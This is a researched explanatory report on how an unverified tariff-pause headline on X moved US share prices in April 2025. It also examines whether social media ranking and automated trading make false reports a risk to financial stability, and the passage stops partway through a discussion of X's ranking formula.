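# False information, social media ranking and automated trading: effects on market expectations and financial stability

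## How a false report can reach a market price

Share prices depend on what investors believe. Investors now get much of their news from social media, where anyone can post and ranking software determines which posts reach a large audience. Programs also place many of the orders on stock exchanges, and some trade on a headline before any person has read it. Together, these systems let an unverified claim change prices within minutes. Regulators, economists and media researchers disagree about how dangerous this is. A false headline may only misprice shares for a quarter of an hour, but some fear it could also set off losses and withdrawals that damage banks and the wider economy.

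Much of the disagreement depends on the kind of report involved. *Misinformation* is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it knows it is false. *Disinformation* is misinformation spread by someone who knows it is false and means to deceive. An *unverified report* is a claim that nobody has confirmed when people act on it, and it may turn out to be true or false. Accurate news that frightens investors is none of these, however far prices fall.

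### The tariff headline of 7 April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the United States' trading partners, and share prices fell for days. On the evening of Sunday 6 April the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman posted on X calling for a "90-day time out", according to The Insider's *U.S. stock market soars, then crashes within 30 minutes*. At about 8:30 the next morning, New York time, the Fox News host Brian Kilmeade asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether the administration would consider such a pause. Hassett replied that "the president is going to decide what the president's going to decide" and turned to the countries that were negotiating. PolitiFact's fact-check *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied* (Czopek, 2025) transcribes the exchange and traces what happened next.

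At 10:11 Hammer Capital, an X account with at most about a thousand followers, posted in capital letters that, according to Hassett, Trump was weighing a 90-day halt to the tariffs for every country but China. It added that the "mother of all squeezes" was coming, meaning a rush of buying by traders who had bet on falling prices and need to limit their losses. By 10:12 traders were cheering on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, where a reporter described the scene for CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025). At 10:13 "Walter Bloomberg", an anonymous account with some 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, posted the same line with a siren emoji.

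Meanwhile, CNBC's anchors were trying to explain on air why prices had jumped. Carl Quintanilla read the claim aloud, and David Faber immediately added that they were still looking for its source. A banner then appeared on screen without that warning. A CNBC employee had mistaken the claim for a confirmed report, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. Reuters then published the claim, citing CNBC. At 10:33 a CNBC correspondent reported that the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the story "fake news", and a White House account on X repeated the denial five minutes later. Reuters withdrew its report at 12:28.

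Reporters who reconstructed the morning's timeline, including a team at NBC News, agree on the order of most events, and their times for the rest differ by a few minutes. A dash means the account gives no clear time.

| Event on 7 April | Czopek | CNN | NBC News | The Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassett interview | about 8:30 | about 8:30 | – | 8:24 |
| Prices jump | from 10:09 | about 10:12 | just after 10:10 | 10:11 |
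| First X post found | 10:11 | 10:11 | 10:11 | 10:11 |
| "Walter Bloomberg" post | 10:13 | 10:13 | – | 10:13 |
| CNBC mentions the claim | about 10:14 | by 10:15 | about 10:14 | 10:15 |
| Prices turn down | – | – | – | 10:17 |
| Reuters carries the claim | – | 10:19 | 10:20 | 10:20 |
| White House denial on CNBC | 10:33 | – | – | 10:33 |

The second row matters most because, if prices were climbing at 10:09, the posts on X may not have started the move. The New World's *Was Trump's market carnage the plan all along?* describes a small rally that began at about 9:45 and had sped up by 10:09. Traders also had another reason for optimism, since the European Commission had published an offer at 10:01 to abolish duties on American industrial goods. Hammer Capital later claimed that "trading desks" had begun circulating the headline at 10:09, and the owner of the Walter Bloomberg account gave *The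 Wall Street Journal* the same time. If so, professionals were passing the rumour around privately before it reached X, but nobody has produced a message to prove it. NBC News asked Goldman Sachs about a screenshot that seemed to show a note from the bank with the headline, and the bank found no evidence that it was authentic.

Still, a hopeful mood does not ordinarily add 6% to share prices in ten minutes, so the headline remains the most likely cause of most of the rise, however it reached traders. Reuters cannot have contributed much to the rise, because its alert came after prices had peaked. Prices began to fall about a quarter of an hour before the White House denial appeared on CNBC, so traders were already doubting the headline. At 10:14, while prices were still rising, *A report says Hassett says Trump mulling 90-day pause on tariffs* (2025), a post on the market news site investingLive,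 warned that the headline was everywhere, that its source was unclear and that it might be wrong.

Estimates of the swing vary more than the reported times. Connecticut Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) gives the best-known figure, $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, from Dow Jones Market Data. The Journal's *How one tweet sent the US stock market* reports that the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, rose nearly 6% from its level just before the headline, and that more than $2.2 trillion of the gain had disappeared by 10:40. Roberts (2025), in *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*, reports a rise of over 7%, and Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* reports an 8% swing in about half an hour. The estimates probably differ partly because they start from different points, since a rise measured from the morning's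 low includes the recovery that was already under way. The dollar figures value every listed share at the price of the latest trade, so they don't measure money that changed hands. Only people who bought or sold during those minutes gained or lost directly from the swing. The S&P 500 ended the day down 0.2%.

### The pause that came two days later

Shortly after 1 p.m. on 9 April, Trump announced a 90-day pause. *Modifying Reciprocal Tariff Rates To Reflect Trading Partner Retaliation and Alignment* (Federal Register, 2025) suspended the country-by-country tariffs for every country but China, much as the false headline had described. A 10% tariff stayed in place, and China's rate rose to 125%. The S&P 500 gained 9.5%, one of its largest daily rises since the Second World War (ABC News, *The Latest*, 2025). Monday's buyers had therefore judged the value of such news fairly well, but were wrong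 to believe that Hassett had announced it.

The claim about Trump may have been true. On 7 April he told reporters "we're not looking at that", and Leavitt repeated the denial the next day. However, *Trump says he will pause tariffs for 90 days* (Ordoñez, 2025) reports that, after the reversal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters Trump had made the decision on Sunday, the day before the headline. *Flip flop* (Sherman, 2025), by contrast, quotes Trump as having thought about a pause "over the last few days" and settled on it early that Wednesday morning. Bessent had an obvious interest in presenting a retreat as a plan, so his version deserves some suspicion. But Trump's remark alone leaves it quite possible that he was considering a pause on Monday.

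The headline falsely attributed a statement to Hassett, and that part was misinformation. Its underlying claim, that Trump was considering a pause, was unverified. An official source denied it, but it may have been true. PolitiFact rated the posts false on 8 April and added a note about the real pause the next day. No one has shown that the headline was disinformation. The person behind Hammer Capital denied inventing it but said publicly that they had traded on the swing.

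### From claim to price

The episode has six links that recur in some form whenever a false report reaches a market price: an origin, ranking and reposting, news media, trading programs, other investors and a correction.

The headline's origin is still uncertain. The usual explanation is that someone misinterpreted the interview. The Daily Dot points to a "yep" that Hassett said before answering, which a hasty listener could have taken for his answer. But this cannot be the full explanation, because the headline included an exception for China that Hassett did not mention.

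The claim then spread on X far beyond the first account's followers. *Amplification* is the extra audience a post gets because a platform's ranking system recommends it. X sells a blue badge that once marked a verified identity and now gives paying users wider reach. Both accounts had one, as did dozens of others that reshared the claim. The Walter Bloomberg post drew an estimated 1.2 million views within half an hour. It is unclear how many of those views came from ranking and how many from people who already followed the account. Kate Starbird, who studies disinformation at the University of Washington, told NPR that rumours on such systems "spread extremely quickly, while corrections lag far behind". Whether ranking favours false posts over true ones is a separate, harder question.

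News outlets that investors trusted repeated the claim, and the sourcing became circular. CNBC's anchors found the headline while looking for a cause of the price rise, and Reuters cited CNBC. Benzinga, a small newswire, also sent out the claim, which then reached the Bloomberg terminals where professionals read their news. When reporters asked Hammer Capital for a source, the account pointed to a Reuters headline published nine minutes after its own post. The price rise caused by the rumour also became evidence for it. The people who run the Walter Bloomberg account told *The Wall Street Journal* that they had seen the headline on another account and judged it credible "given the market movement". Economists call this kind of behaviour *herding*, which means following what others do instead of one's own information.

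Automated trading can speed up the same cycle. *High-frequency trading* is automated trading that places and cancels orders within fractions of a second. A *news-reading algorithm* turns the text of a headline or post into a trading signal without a person reading it. NBC News reported that many investors used such algorithms and that the market reacted to the headline instantly. That is plausible, but no one has published a breakdown of who bought between 10:08 and 10:18, and the cheering on the exchange floor shows that people were reacting too.

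A wave of orders moves the price more when *liquidity* is low, meaning that little can be bought or sold without moving the price far. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (April 2025) described stock market liquidity as already low and worse in April. The same burst of buying would probably have moved prices less in a calmer month.

Other investors joined in because the claim fitted what they hoped for. *Market expectations* are what investors believe about future prices, profits, policy and one another's behaviour, as shown in prices and surveys. Many traders already thought that Trump might delay the tariffs due that week, according to the day's market summary on investingLive, and *The end of the world, or an artificial crisis?* calls the market at the time "binary". Suppose, for example, that investors think an index is worth 110 if the tariffs are paused and 100 if they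 go ahead. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives a price of 100 + 10*p*, where *p* is the probability of a pause. If a headline raises *p* from 0.2 to 0.8, the price rises from 102 to 108, or nearly 6%, although no company's business has changed. Investors who don't believe the headline may also buy if they expect others to believe it and hope to sell to them.

Prices had given back most of the gain by about 10:40, but Reuters did not withdraw its report until 12:28. The official denial took about ten minutes according to investingLive's summary, and an hour according to Roberts. The reliability of a correction also depends on its source. Traders who sold because of the White House's denial were relying on a statement that the White House superseded within two days.

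### Why a large price move is not a systemic event

*Systemic risk* is the risk that a shock impairs the financial system as a whole and so harms the wider economy. The Federal Reserve calls a financial system stable when banks, other lenders and markets can still finance households and businesses after a shock. Under that definition, a price can fall a long way without a systemic event, as long as loans, payments and trading continue.

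The Federal Reserve separates *shocks*, which are hard to predict, from *vulnerabilities*, the weaknesses that make a shock worse. One vulnerability is heavy borrowing by investors. A fund that has bought shares with borrowed money must post more collateral when their price falls. If it lacks the cash, it has to sell shares, which pushes the price down further, and the next fund must then post more collateral too. Another vulnerability is short-term funding. A bank or fund that has promised to return money on demand, but holds assets that are slow to sell, may have to sell them at a loss when many people ask for their money at once. A false report would be a shock in this scheme, and the harm would depend mostly on the vulnerabilities already present.

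April 2025 is a fair test because that month's accurate news moved prices much more than the false headline did. In the speech *A View on Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve governor Cook (2025) said the main stock indices had fallen almost 20% from their February peaks, with more than half of the fall in seven days. Some hedge funds sold in a hurry, but apparently in limited volumes. Investors withdrew large sums from some bond and loan funds, which were able to pay them. Government bonds became harder to trade, but only about as much as would be expected with such turbulent prices, and far less than in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Short-term funding held up throughout. By 2 May the S&P 500 was back at its 2 April level (Associated Press, *How the stock market made back all its losses*, 2025).

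By comparison, half an hour of wrong prices on one Monday was a small shock, and prices rose at first. Cook's explanation for the calm outcome includes the caveat that large price falls can feed on themselves when borrowing is excessive or when funds and banks cannot sell assets fast enough to pay what they owe. A false report at such a time could do more harm than this one did. So could a report that threatened a bank's funding directly, by persuading depositors to withdraw their money.

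## Three views of the danger

The tariff headline of 7 April 2025 supports at least three readings, each of which reflects a more general view of false reports. On the corrupted-information view, the headline exposed a news system so unreliable that the unreliability itself threatens finance. On the noise view, the market made a mistake and corrected it within half an hour, at the expense of people who traded in haste. On the vulnerability view, the headline did little damage only because lenders, funds and banks were strong enough that morning to withstand it.

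### Corrupted information as a systemic risk

An early version of this worry followed the rise of GameStop, a video game retailer. In January 2021 small investors on the Reddit forum wallstreetbets helped to push its shares from $20 to $483 in two weeks, and the price fell back in the next two. Biancotti and Ciocca (2021), in *Financial Markets and Social Media*, considered what might happen if a hostile government or a criminal group steered such a crowd. They conceded that nobody had evidence of this in GameStop's case, and that open discussion among small investors can make markets more efficient. But they thought the platforms were easy to exploit. Recommendation systems lead people with unusual interests towards more extreme material, fake accounts can simulate a crowd, and a few influential users sway everyone else, so an attacker needs to recruit only those few. Someone who wanted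 to disrupt an economy might prefer this to hacking a bank, because the risk of detection and retaliation is lower.

Jalli (2025), in *Reframing misinformation as informational-systemic risk in the age of societal volatility*, makes a broader claim that covers politics and public health as well as finance. Jalli uses *informational-systemic risk* to mean the danger that degraded or manipulated information will destabilise several connected systems at once, with effects far beyond the media. In the Federal Reserve's vocabulary of shocks and vulnerabilities, Jalli is arguing that bad information is a vulnerability, because the channels that carry it remain weak after any one falsehood has passed.

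For financial markets, the argument has four premises:

1. False material costs very little to make, and generative AI makes it cheaper and more convincing.
2. Platforms reward posts that hold attention, whether or not they are accurate, so a falsehood can reach a huge audience almost at once.
3. People who see the same falsehood at the same time tend to make the same mistake.
4. Markets, banks, news outlets and governments depend on one another, so a mistake in one place spreads to others.

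The conclusion is that a financial crisis could begin with corrupted information, and that correcting falsehoods one at a time would not prevent it.

The third premise matters most for prices. Biancotti and Ciocca describe an asset price as an average of different points of view, and averaging removes mistakes only when people make different ones. Suppose *n* investors each estimate a share's value with an error of standard deviation σ, and any two investors' errors have correlation ρ. The standard deviation of the average error is then σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). With 10,000 investors whose errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), the average is typically wrong by σ/100. If they have all read the same false post and ρ rises to 0.25, the average is typically wrong by about σ/2, and adding more investors barely reduces the error.

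Jalli also argues that a falsehood can do harm without convincing many people. It may be enough for a few people in key positions, such as journalists or policymakers, to believe it. On 7 April one CNBC employee's mistake put the tariff claim on television screens across Wall Street. When false posts circulate widely, the truth becomes harder to find, even for people who believe none of them. Rebutting them also takes time that institutions need for other work. During Hurricanes Harvey and Irma, for example, officials had to divert resources to debunking rumours about shelters and identity checks.

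In *Narrative Integrity Risk*, Beall, Blask and Reynolds (2026) use "narrative integrity" for the accuracy, authenticity and resilience of the online information on which people base decisions. Companies usually rate a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact. They argue that this works for a flood, which does not respond to defences, but that someone who deliberately spreads false reports can watch how a company reacts and change tactics. The likelihood of an attack therefore depends partly on the defences, and a fixed estimate of it will be wrong as soon as the attacker adapts. This argument applies only to disinformation, and the tariff headline may have been an honest mistake.

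The article's examples are weaker than its reasoning. Beall and colleagues say that AI-enabled, coordinated manipulation of markets is "already well underway". They cite about 770 AI-generated Facebook advertisements that lured people into cryptocurrency scams, and a faked video call that led an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer more than £20 million. These frauds targeted individuals and one company, and the article does not link either to a change in market prices.

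Beall and colleagues' main financial example is the bank runs of 2023. They write that the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, confirmed that "social media manipulation" had influenced depositors. But the posts they describe came from apparent customers of Silicon Valley Bank who were discussing its problems and their own plans to withdraw money, and may have been sincere and accurate. They also describe people rearranging true facts about a firm to suggest that it is about to fail. If the arrangement misleads, it is misinformation, but a customer's accurate warning is not. If both count as corrupted information, almost any panic can be attributed to it. Beall and Blask are executives of QuietWire, which builds systems for preserving institutional memory, one of the article's recommendations to firms.

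Singh and Jagolinzer (2026), in *Cognitive manipulation and AI will shape disinformation in 2026*, make a more modest claim about the economy. They call disorder in the information system "a destabilizing systemic force", but say only that it makes downturns worse, not that it starts them. They cite the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, which ranks false and misleading information among the top short-term global risks. The ranking comes from a survey of experts' perceptions, so it is better evidence of their concern than of actual damage.

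Some of the dispute is over the definition of systemic risk. Jalli defines it by how a disturbance spreads through networks and interacts with hidden weaknesses, and says explicitly that scale is not the defining feature. The tariff headline might qualify under this definition, though it does not under the Federal Reserve's. Calling misinformation a systemic risk in Jalli's sense therefore does not imply that it could cause a banking crisis.

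### False reports as brief noise

Beall and colleagues attribute the opposite view to the company leaders they hope to persuade. They write that these leaders dismiss manipulation as noise and assume that markets are "too efficient to be swayed by rumor". In an *efficient* market, prices quickly reflect the available information. In this form the view is wrong, because a rumour added about 6% to American share prices on 7 April. A stronger version is that false reports do move prices, but the errors are too brief to matter much.

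One argument for this view is that a false headline that moves the whole market usually concerns a prominent person or institution, who can deny it publicly and has good reason to do so fast. Traders can also profit by finding out the truth before the denial arrives, and the larger the error, the more they can earn by correcting it. In the earlier example, a false headline pushed the index from 102 to 108. A trader who establishes that the official said nothing new can sell at 108 and buy back at 102, and this selling helps to bring the price down.

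This also answers part of the argument about shared mistakes. Investors who trade more money have more influence on prices, so a few well-informed traders with a lot of capital can outweigh thousands of small investors who have all read the same post. Biancotti and Ciocca cite two estimates of how much individual investors traded in the United States around 2020 and 2021. The data firm IHS Markit put their share at roughly 3% of total volume, and Morgan Stanley put it at 10–15% for the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares. People who get their news from a Reddit forum can therefore move a small company's shares much more easily than the whole market.

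The last step in the argument is that the losses are only transfers between traders. Someone who buys at 108 and sells at 102 loses 6, but whoever took the other side of those trades gains 6. Companies do not close factories or cancel investments because their share price was wrong for ten minutes. If denials come fast, traders profit from correcting the price, and the losses are only transfers, then a false report is a problem of fairness and perhaps of fraud, but not a threat to the financial system.

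The events of 7 April fit this account fairly well, since traders had started to correct the error before the White House denial reached CNBC. But professionals had helped to cause the error, and they were not quick to recognise that a post from an obscure account was false.

Correction is also riskier than the simple example suggests. No known false report caused GameStop's rise, but the episode shows how long a crowd can hold a price far from where it later settles. A trader who bet against the shares at $100 would have been losing $383 a share at the peak, and one who had borrowed to make that bet might have had to give up before the price fell. According to the economist Jayanth Varma, whom Biancotti and Ciocca cite, some buyers did not mind losing money because they cared about more than profit. The noise view's assumption that people on the wrong side of a trade will want to get out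 once they see their mistake does not hold for such buyers.

A rumour that a bank is about to fail is an even harder case. The bank's denial proves little, because a failing bank would say the same thing. Withdrawals can also make the rumour true, since the bank may have to sell assets at a loss to pay depositors. A trader can bet on the bank's survival, but that does not stop the withdrawals. The noise view is therefore most convincing for claims that somebody can check at once, such as whether an official said certain words, and least convincing where people's reaction to a claim determines whether it comes true.

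Another objection to the noise view is that it treats each false report as a separate event that ends with its correction. If false headlines became common, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell shares would more often trade with someone better informed. To protect themselves, they would widen the gap between their buying and selling prices, which would lower liquidity for everyone. This effect is a financial form of Jalli's point that the truth is becoming harder to find, and it would not be visible in any single episode.

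### False reports as one trigger among many

The vulnerability view focuses on the financial system's weak points and treats news as one of many possible triggers for a crisis. Triggers vary widely, but they lead to crises in only a few ways, chiefly through forced selling and sudden withdrawals. These mechanisms work the same way whether the original news was true, false or unverified. On this view, authorities should concentrate on borrowing and funding, and give a false report no more attention than any other trigger of the same size.

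Borrowing is the clearest example. Suppose a fund owns shares worth 100, bought with 20 of its own money and 80 of borrowed money, and its lender will not let it hold shares worth more than five times its own stake. If prices fall by 6%, the shares are worth 94 and the fund's stake is 14, so it may hold only 70. It has to sell 24, about a quarter of its portfolio, into a falling market, while an investor without debt does not have to sell anything. How long the error lasts also matters, because a lender that checks the position only at the close of trading will not force a sale if the price has recovered by then.

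Deposits work in a similar way. A government guarantee covers each customer's deposits up to a limit, and anything above it is *uninsured*. If a company has $750,000 above the limit and sees a 1% chance that its bank will fail and that it will lose a tenth of that sum, its expected loss is $750. It can avoid this by spending a few minutes moving the money. A household whose savings are fully insured can ignore the same rumour. The same post might therefore cause a run on a bank with mostly uninsured deposits but not on one with mostly insured deposits.

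Central banks and international regulators work largely within this framework. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 group of large economies about the main threats. The FSB (2026) announcement of that letter and the summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) list very similar threats. A dash in the table means that the announcement or the summary does not mention the item.

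| Concern | August letter, as announced | July report, summary |
|---|---|---|
| Asset prices | stretched, particularly for AI-related investments | stretched on some measures, with a few AI companies driving share prices |
| Government debt | fragile markets | high borrowing, and heavy use of debt by a few hedge funds |
| Private credit (loans by funds rather than banks) | vulnerable | high leverage, opacity, and some funds limiting withdrawals |
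| Borrowing to buy shares | rising, and could amplify a fall | substantially higher since December 2025 |
| Advanced AI | cyber risk | cyber and operational risk |
| Uninsured deposits | – | – |
| Misinformation | – | – |

The two lists are not independent, since Bailey also sits on the committee responsible for the Bank's report. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quotes his letter, in which he stresses that borrowing is "interacting with high valuations and market concentration". The Bank's report shares this concern and cites information from supervisors suggesting that the balances through which banks finance hedge funds' share positions rose by about 40% worldwide in a year. It also reports that American exchange-traded funds that use borrowing to multiply the daily return on shares held around $200 billion. Every day, these funds buy after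 prices rise and sell after prices fall, which exaggerates both movements. They are still small compared with ordinary exchange-traded share funds, which hold $15 trillion.

Other official lists from 2026 are much the same. In April the FSB (2026) named concentrated borrowing outside the banks and "liquidity mismatches", meaning promises to repay investors sooner than the assets behind them can be sold. In October it singled out volatile government bonds, private credit and AI, in a statement that Basar (2026) reproduces in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*. In November the European Central Bank (ECB) warned in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that rising borrowing and withdrawals could expose weaknesses in investment funds.

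Recent shocks show why officials think this way. After war broke out in the Middle East in February 2026, hedge funds cut their debt-funded positions in British government bonds, which amplified the price moves, although the market kept working. The July report recalls two more serious episodes, the rush for cash in March 2020 and the crisis among British pension investment funds in autumn 2022. Accurate news set off both, about the pandemic in the first case and a British government's budget plans in the second. According to the Bank of England's November 2026 report, hedge funds cutting their debts also seem to have contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs during a period of real political and fiscal uncertainty in France. Spillovers to other markets were limited.

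The lists may omit misinformation partly because they mostly name weaknesses, and a false report would be a shock. But officials do mention some shocks, including the Middle East conflict and cyber-attacks, so they probably consider false reports less urgent, though not necessarily harmless. Beall and colleagues point out that the FSB itself examined the part social media played in the bank runs of 2023. The lists also omit uninsured deposits, which may reflect the condition of British banks. The Bank's summary describes them as well capitalised and highly liquid, but other countries' banks may be in a different position.

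Officials' fears about cyber-attacks also bring them closer to the corrupted-information view than the lists suggest. The FSB's summary of the August letter warns that AI could change cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across the market. In the worst of the Bank of England's three scenarios, attacks weaken confidence, especially if nobody can judge their scale as they happen. People would then have little but rumour to go on, and a bank whose computers were down could find it hard to refute a false report that it had lost its records.

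The most serious difficulty for the vulnerability view is that attackers can adapt their timing. Suppose markets are fragile on 5% of days. Only one in twenty false reports released at random will land on a fragile day, but an attacker who can recognise those days will choose one every time, which makes each attempt twenty times as likely to come when the system is weak. Central banks regularly publish accounts of the system's weaknesses, which could help an attacker identify them. A supporter of the vulnerability view can reply that less borrowing and safer funding would leave fewer fragile days. This is a good reply, but a supporter who makes it concedes that the threat and the weakness are connected, and that false reports may differ from other triggers.

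### Where the views part

The three views make different predictions about six matters of fact.

- **Do platforms' ranking systems carry false reports further than true ones?** If they do, the corrupted-information view gains; if they spread anything alarming, true or false, the vulnerability view looks better.
- **Do trading programs magnify a false headline or correct it?** Magnification would favour the corrupted-information view and fast correction the noise view, while a result that depended on liquidity would favour the vulnerability view.
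- **How far do prices move after a false report, and how soon do they recover?** Recovery within minutes or hours supports the noise view, errors that last for days or weeks support the corrupted-information view, and much larger errors in thinly traded or heavily indebted markets support the vulnerability view.
- **Do investors' expectations stay changed after a correction?** Lasting changes would be the best evidence for the corrupted-information view, because the noise view says that a corrected falsehood leaves little behind.
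- **Can false posts cause a run on a sound bank?** The corrupted-information view needs cases in which they have, whereas runs confined to weak banks with many uninsured deposits would favour the vulnerability view.
- **Do AI trading agents, programs built on large language models that decide on trades, all react to a false story in the same way?** Similar reactions would strengthen the corrupted-information view's premise about shared mistakes, and agents that doubted the story or traded against it would strengthen the noise view.

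## Whether recommendation systems favour false reports

A false report can reach more people than a true one because readers are keener to share it, or because a platform's software shows it to more people. The corrupted-information view depends on the software having a large effect, since rumours have spread by word of mouth for as long as markets have existed. Most of the evidence comes from X, formerly Twitter. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation code.

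### How X scores a post

*Engagement-based ranking* orders posts by a prediction of how likely each user is to like, share or answer them. Twitter explained its own version in 2023, when it first released the code behind its "For You" feed. Each time a user opens the feed, the system goes through four steps:

1. It picks about 1,500 candidates from hundreds of millions of posts. About half come from accounts the user follows, and most of the rest are posts that suit the tastes of similar users.
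2. A neural network estimates the probability that this particular user will like each candidate, repost it, reply to it and so on.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get the post's score.
4. It sorts the candidates by score and applies some filters, for example to keep the feed varied.

The score is *S* = Σ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the predicted probability of reaction *k* and *w*ₖ is its weight. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

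Suppose a user has a 1% chance of replying to post A, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 10% chance of liking it. Post A's score is 13.5 × 0.01 + 1.0 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.205. For post B the chances are 0.2%, 6% and 23.6%, so its score is 13.5 × 0.002 + 1.0 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.236, which is also 0.205. But two thirds of A's score comes from the chance of a reply, while 87% of B's comes from the chances of a repost or a like, which each take one tap.

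Twitter's ranking score doesn't include an estimate of whether a post is true. Truth can affect the score only through people's reactions, and the published code doesn't show how reactions to true and false posts differ. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. The predictions come from a model trained on users' past behaviour, which the company cannot release without exposing private data. Outsiders therefore can't run the model to find out why some kinds of post do better than others. Narayanan also found that the code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but warned that a doubled score does not mean a doubled audience.

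### The 2026 code and weights

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X released the code of a rebuilt system on 20 January 2026. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, now makes the predictions. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to X, the final score is still a weighted combination of these predictions. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann thought the release was less transparent than it looked, because any bias would now lie in the trained model.

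X published the weights on 13 August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 5 for a quote (a repost with a comment), 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for reporting the post to moderators. Some users concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X then added a note to the code explaining that each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability of the action, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like.

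Cutting the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 breaks the tie between the two example posts and puts the one that draws few replies ahead.

| Contribution to the score | A, 2023 | B, 2023 | A, August 2026 | B, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 0.135 | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Repost | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| Like | 0.050 | 0.118 | 0.050 | 0.118 |
| Total | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.120 | 0.188 |

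The weight on copied links could matter more for market rumours. A 0.5% chance that a user will copy the link adds 0.1 to the score, nearly as much as post A gets from replies, reposts and likes combined. A headline that people want to paste into a chat with a colleague would score higher, whether or not it is true.

The system makes other adjustments after summing a post's score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, explains that the system multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the post's author. It can also move one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to around fifteenth place in a feed. This might now be how a rumour from an account as small as the one that posted the tariff headline in April 2025 first reaches people who don't follow the account.

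X often changes these weights. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who follows the releases, puts the weight of a like at 0.708 by about the end of November 2026. Mick also describes new labels for posts designed to attract replies. These posts may lose the points they would get for replies, though Mick could not confirm that the penalty was active.

### False news in an unranked feed

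The best-known evidence that false news spreads further than true news predates most of these recommendation systems. In *The Spread of True and False News Online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) traced about 126,000 stories, tweeted by some three million people between 2006 and 2017, that six fact-checking organisations had judged true or false. The false stories spread further and faster in every category, especially politics. Automated accounts sped up the spread of true and false stories equally, so the researchers attributed the difference to people, who may have been drawn to the greater novelty of the false stories.

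Twitter showed posts mainly in chronological order until about 2016, so its ranking cannot explain most of the study's findings. The study's comparison of true and false stories is also limited, because fact-checkers mostly examine claims that somebody doubts, and doubtful claims that turn out to be true are not typical true stories. This is less of a drawback for financial rumours, since unverified reports are also doubtful claims.

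Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing Information Diffusion Mechanisms by Matching on Cascade Size*, reanalysed the same data. A *cascade* is a post and all the reposts that descend from it. When they compared true and false cascades of the same size, nearly all the differences in structure disappeared. False stories still produced larger cascades, but they seem to have spread by much the same process as true ones, with each sharer passing them on to slightly more new sharers.

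A slight difference in how readily people share true and false stories can matter a great deal. If each share leads on average to *R* further shares, and *R* is below 1, the expected size of a cascade is 1/(1 − *R*). If *R* is 0.80 for a true story and 0.85 for a false one, the cascades average 5 and 6.7 shares. If a ranking system then shows every post, true or false, to 10% more people, and *R* rises in proportion, the averages become 8.3 and 15.4, and the false story's lead grows from a third to 85%. In this simple model, a ranking system that treats true and false posts alike still widens the gap between them if people were already more likely to share the false ones.

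### What the scoring formula adds

Simulations of ranking often have part of their result built into their starting conditions. Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation*, compared several ways of choosing posts for 200 simulated users. On average, 48% of users were engaging with fake items when the software recommended popular posts, compared with 41% when it chose posts at random and 26% when it matched them to each user's interests. The researchers had given fake items a starting engagement score of 1.5 and real ones 1.0, so a system that promotes popular posts was bound to favour the fake ones.

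In a September 2026 paper, Li and Gao instead took the reactions from real data. They used 40.3 million posts about the American election from May to November 2024, when X was using the 2023 version of its ranking. They could not check every claim, so they labelled posts by the websites they linked to. Posts counted as low-credibility if they linked to sites on Iffy+, a list of known sources of misinformation, and as high-credibility if they linked to mainstream news outlets. Only 2.2% of the posts received a label, partly because nine in ten contained no link.

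Li and Gao first compared posts with the same total engagement. Low-credibility posts averaged 1.6 replies and 3.7 reposts, while high-credibility posts averaged 2.1 replies and 3.2 reposts. Likes were about equal. They regard likes and reposts as fast reactions that need no thought, and replies and quotes as slow ones that require some reading and writing. Low-credibility posts therefore look a little more like post B. The weighted sum lets B's likes make up for its missing replies, which they call *engagement fungibility*.

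To test other scoring formulas, they trained a smaller copy of X's ranking network to predict replies, reposts, likes and quotes. The simulator gave each post an audience proportional to its score and drew reactions at random around the predicted numbers. They tuned the simulator to match real reply counts, then ran 2,500 posts of each kind through several formulas, 100 times each, changing only the formula.

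Their proposed remedy is a gate that holds back a post's score until the system expects enough slow reactions:

*S*gated = *S* × σ((*S*slow − θ)/*c*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

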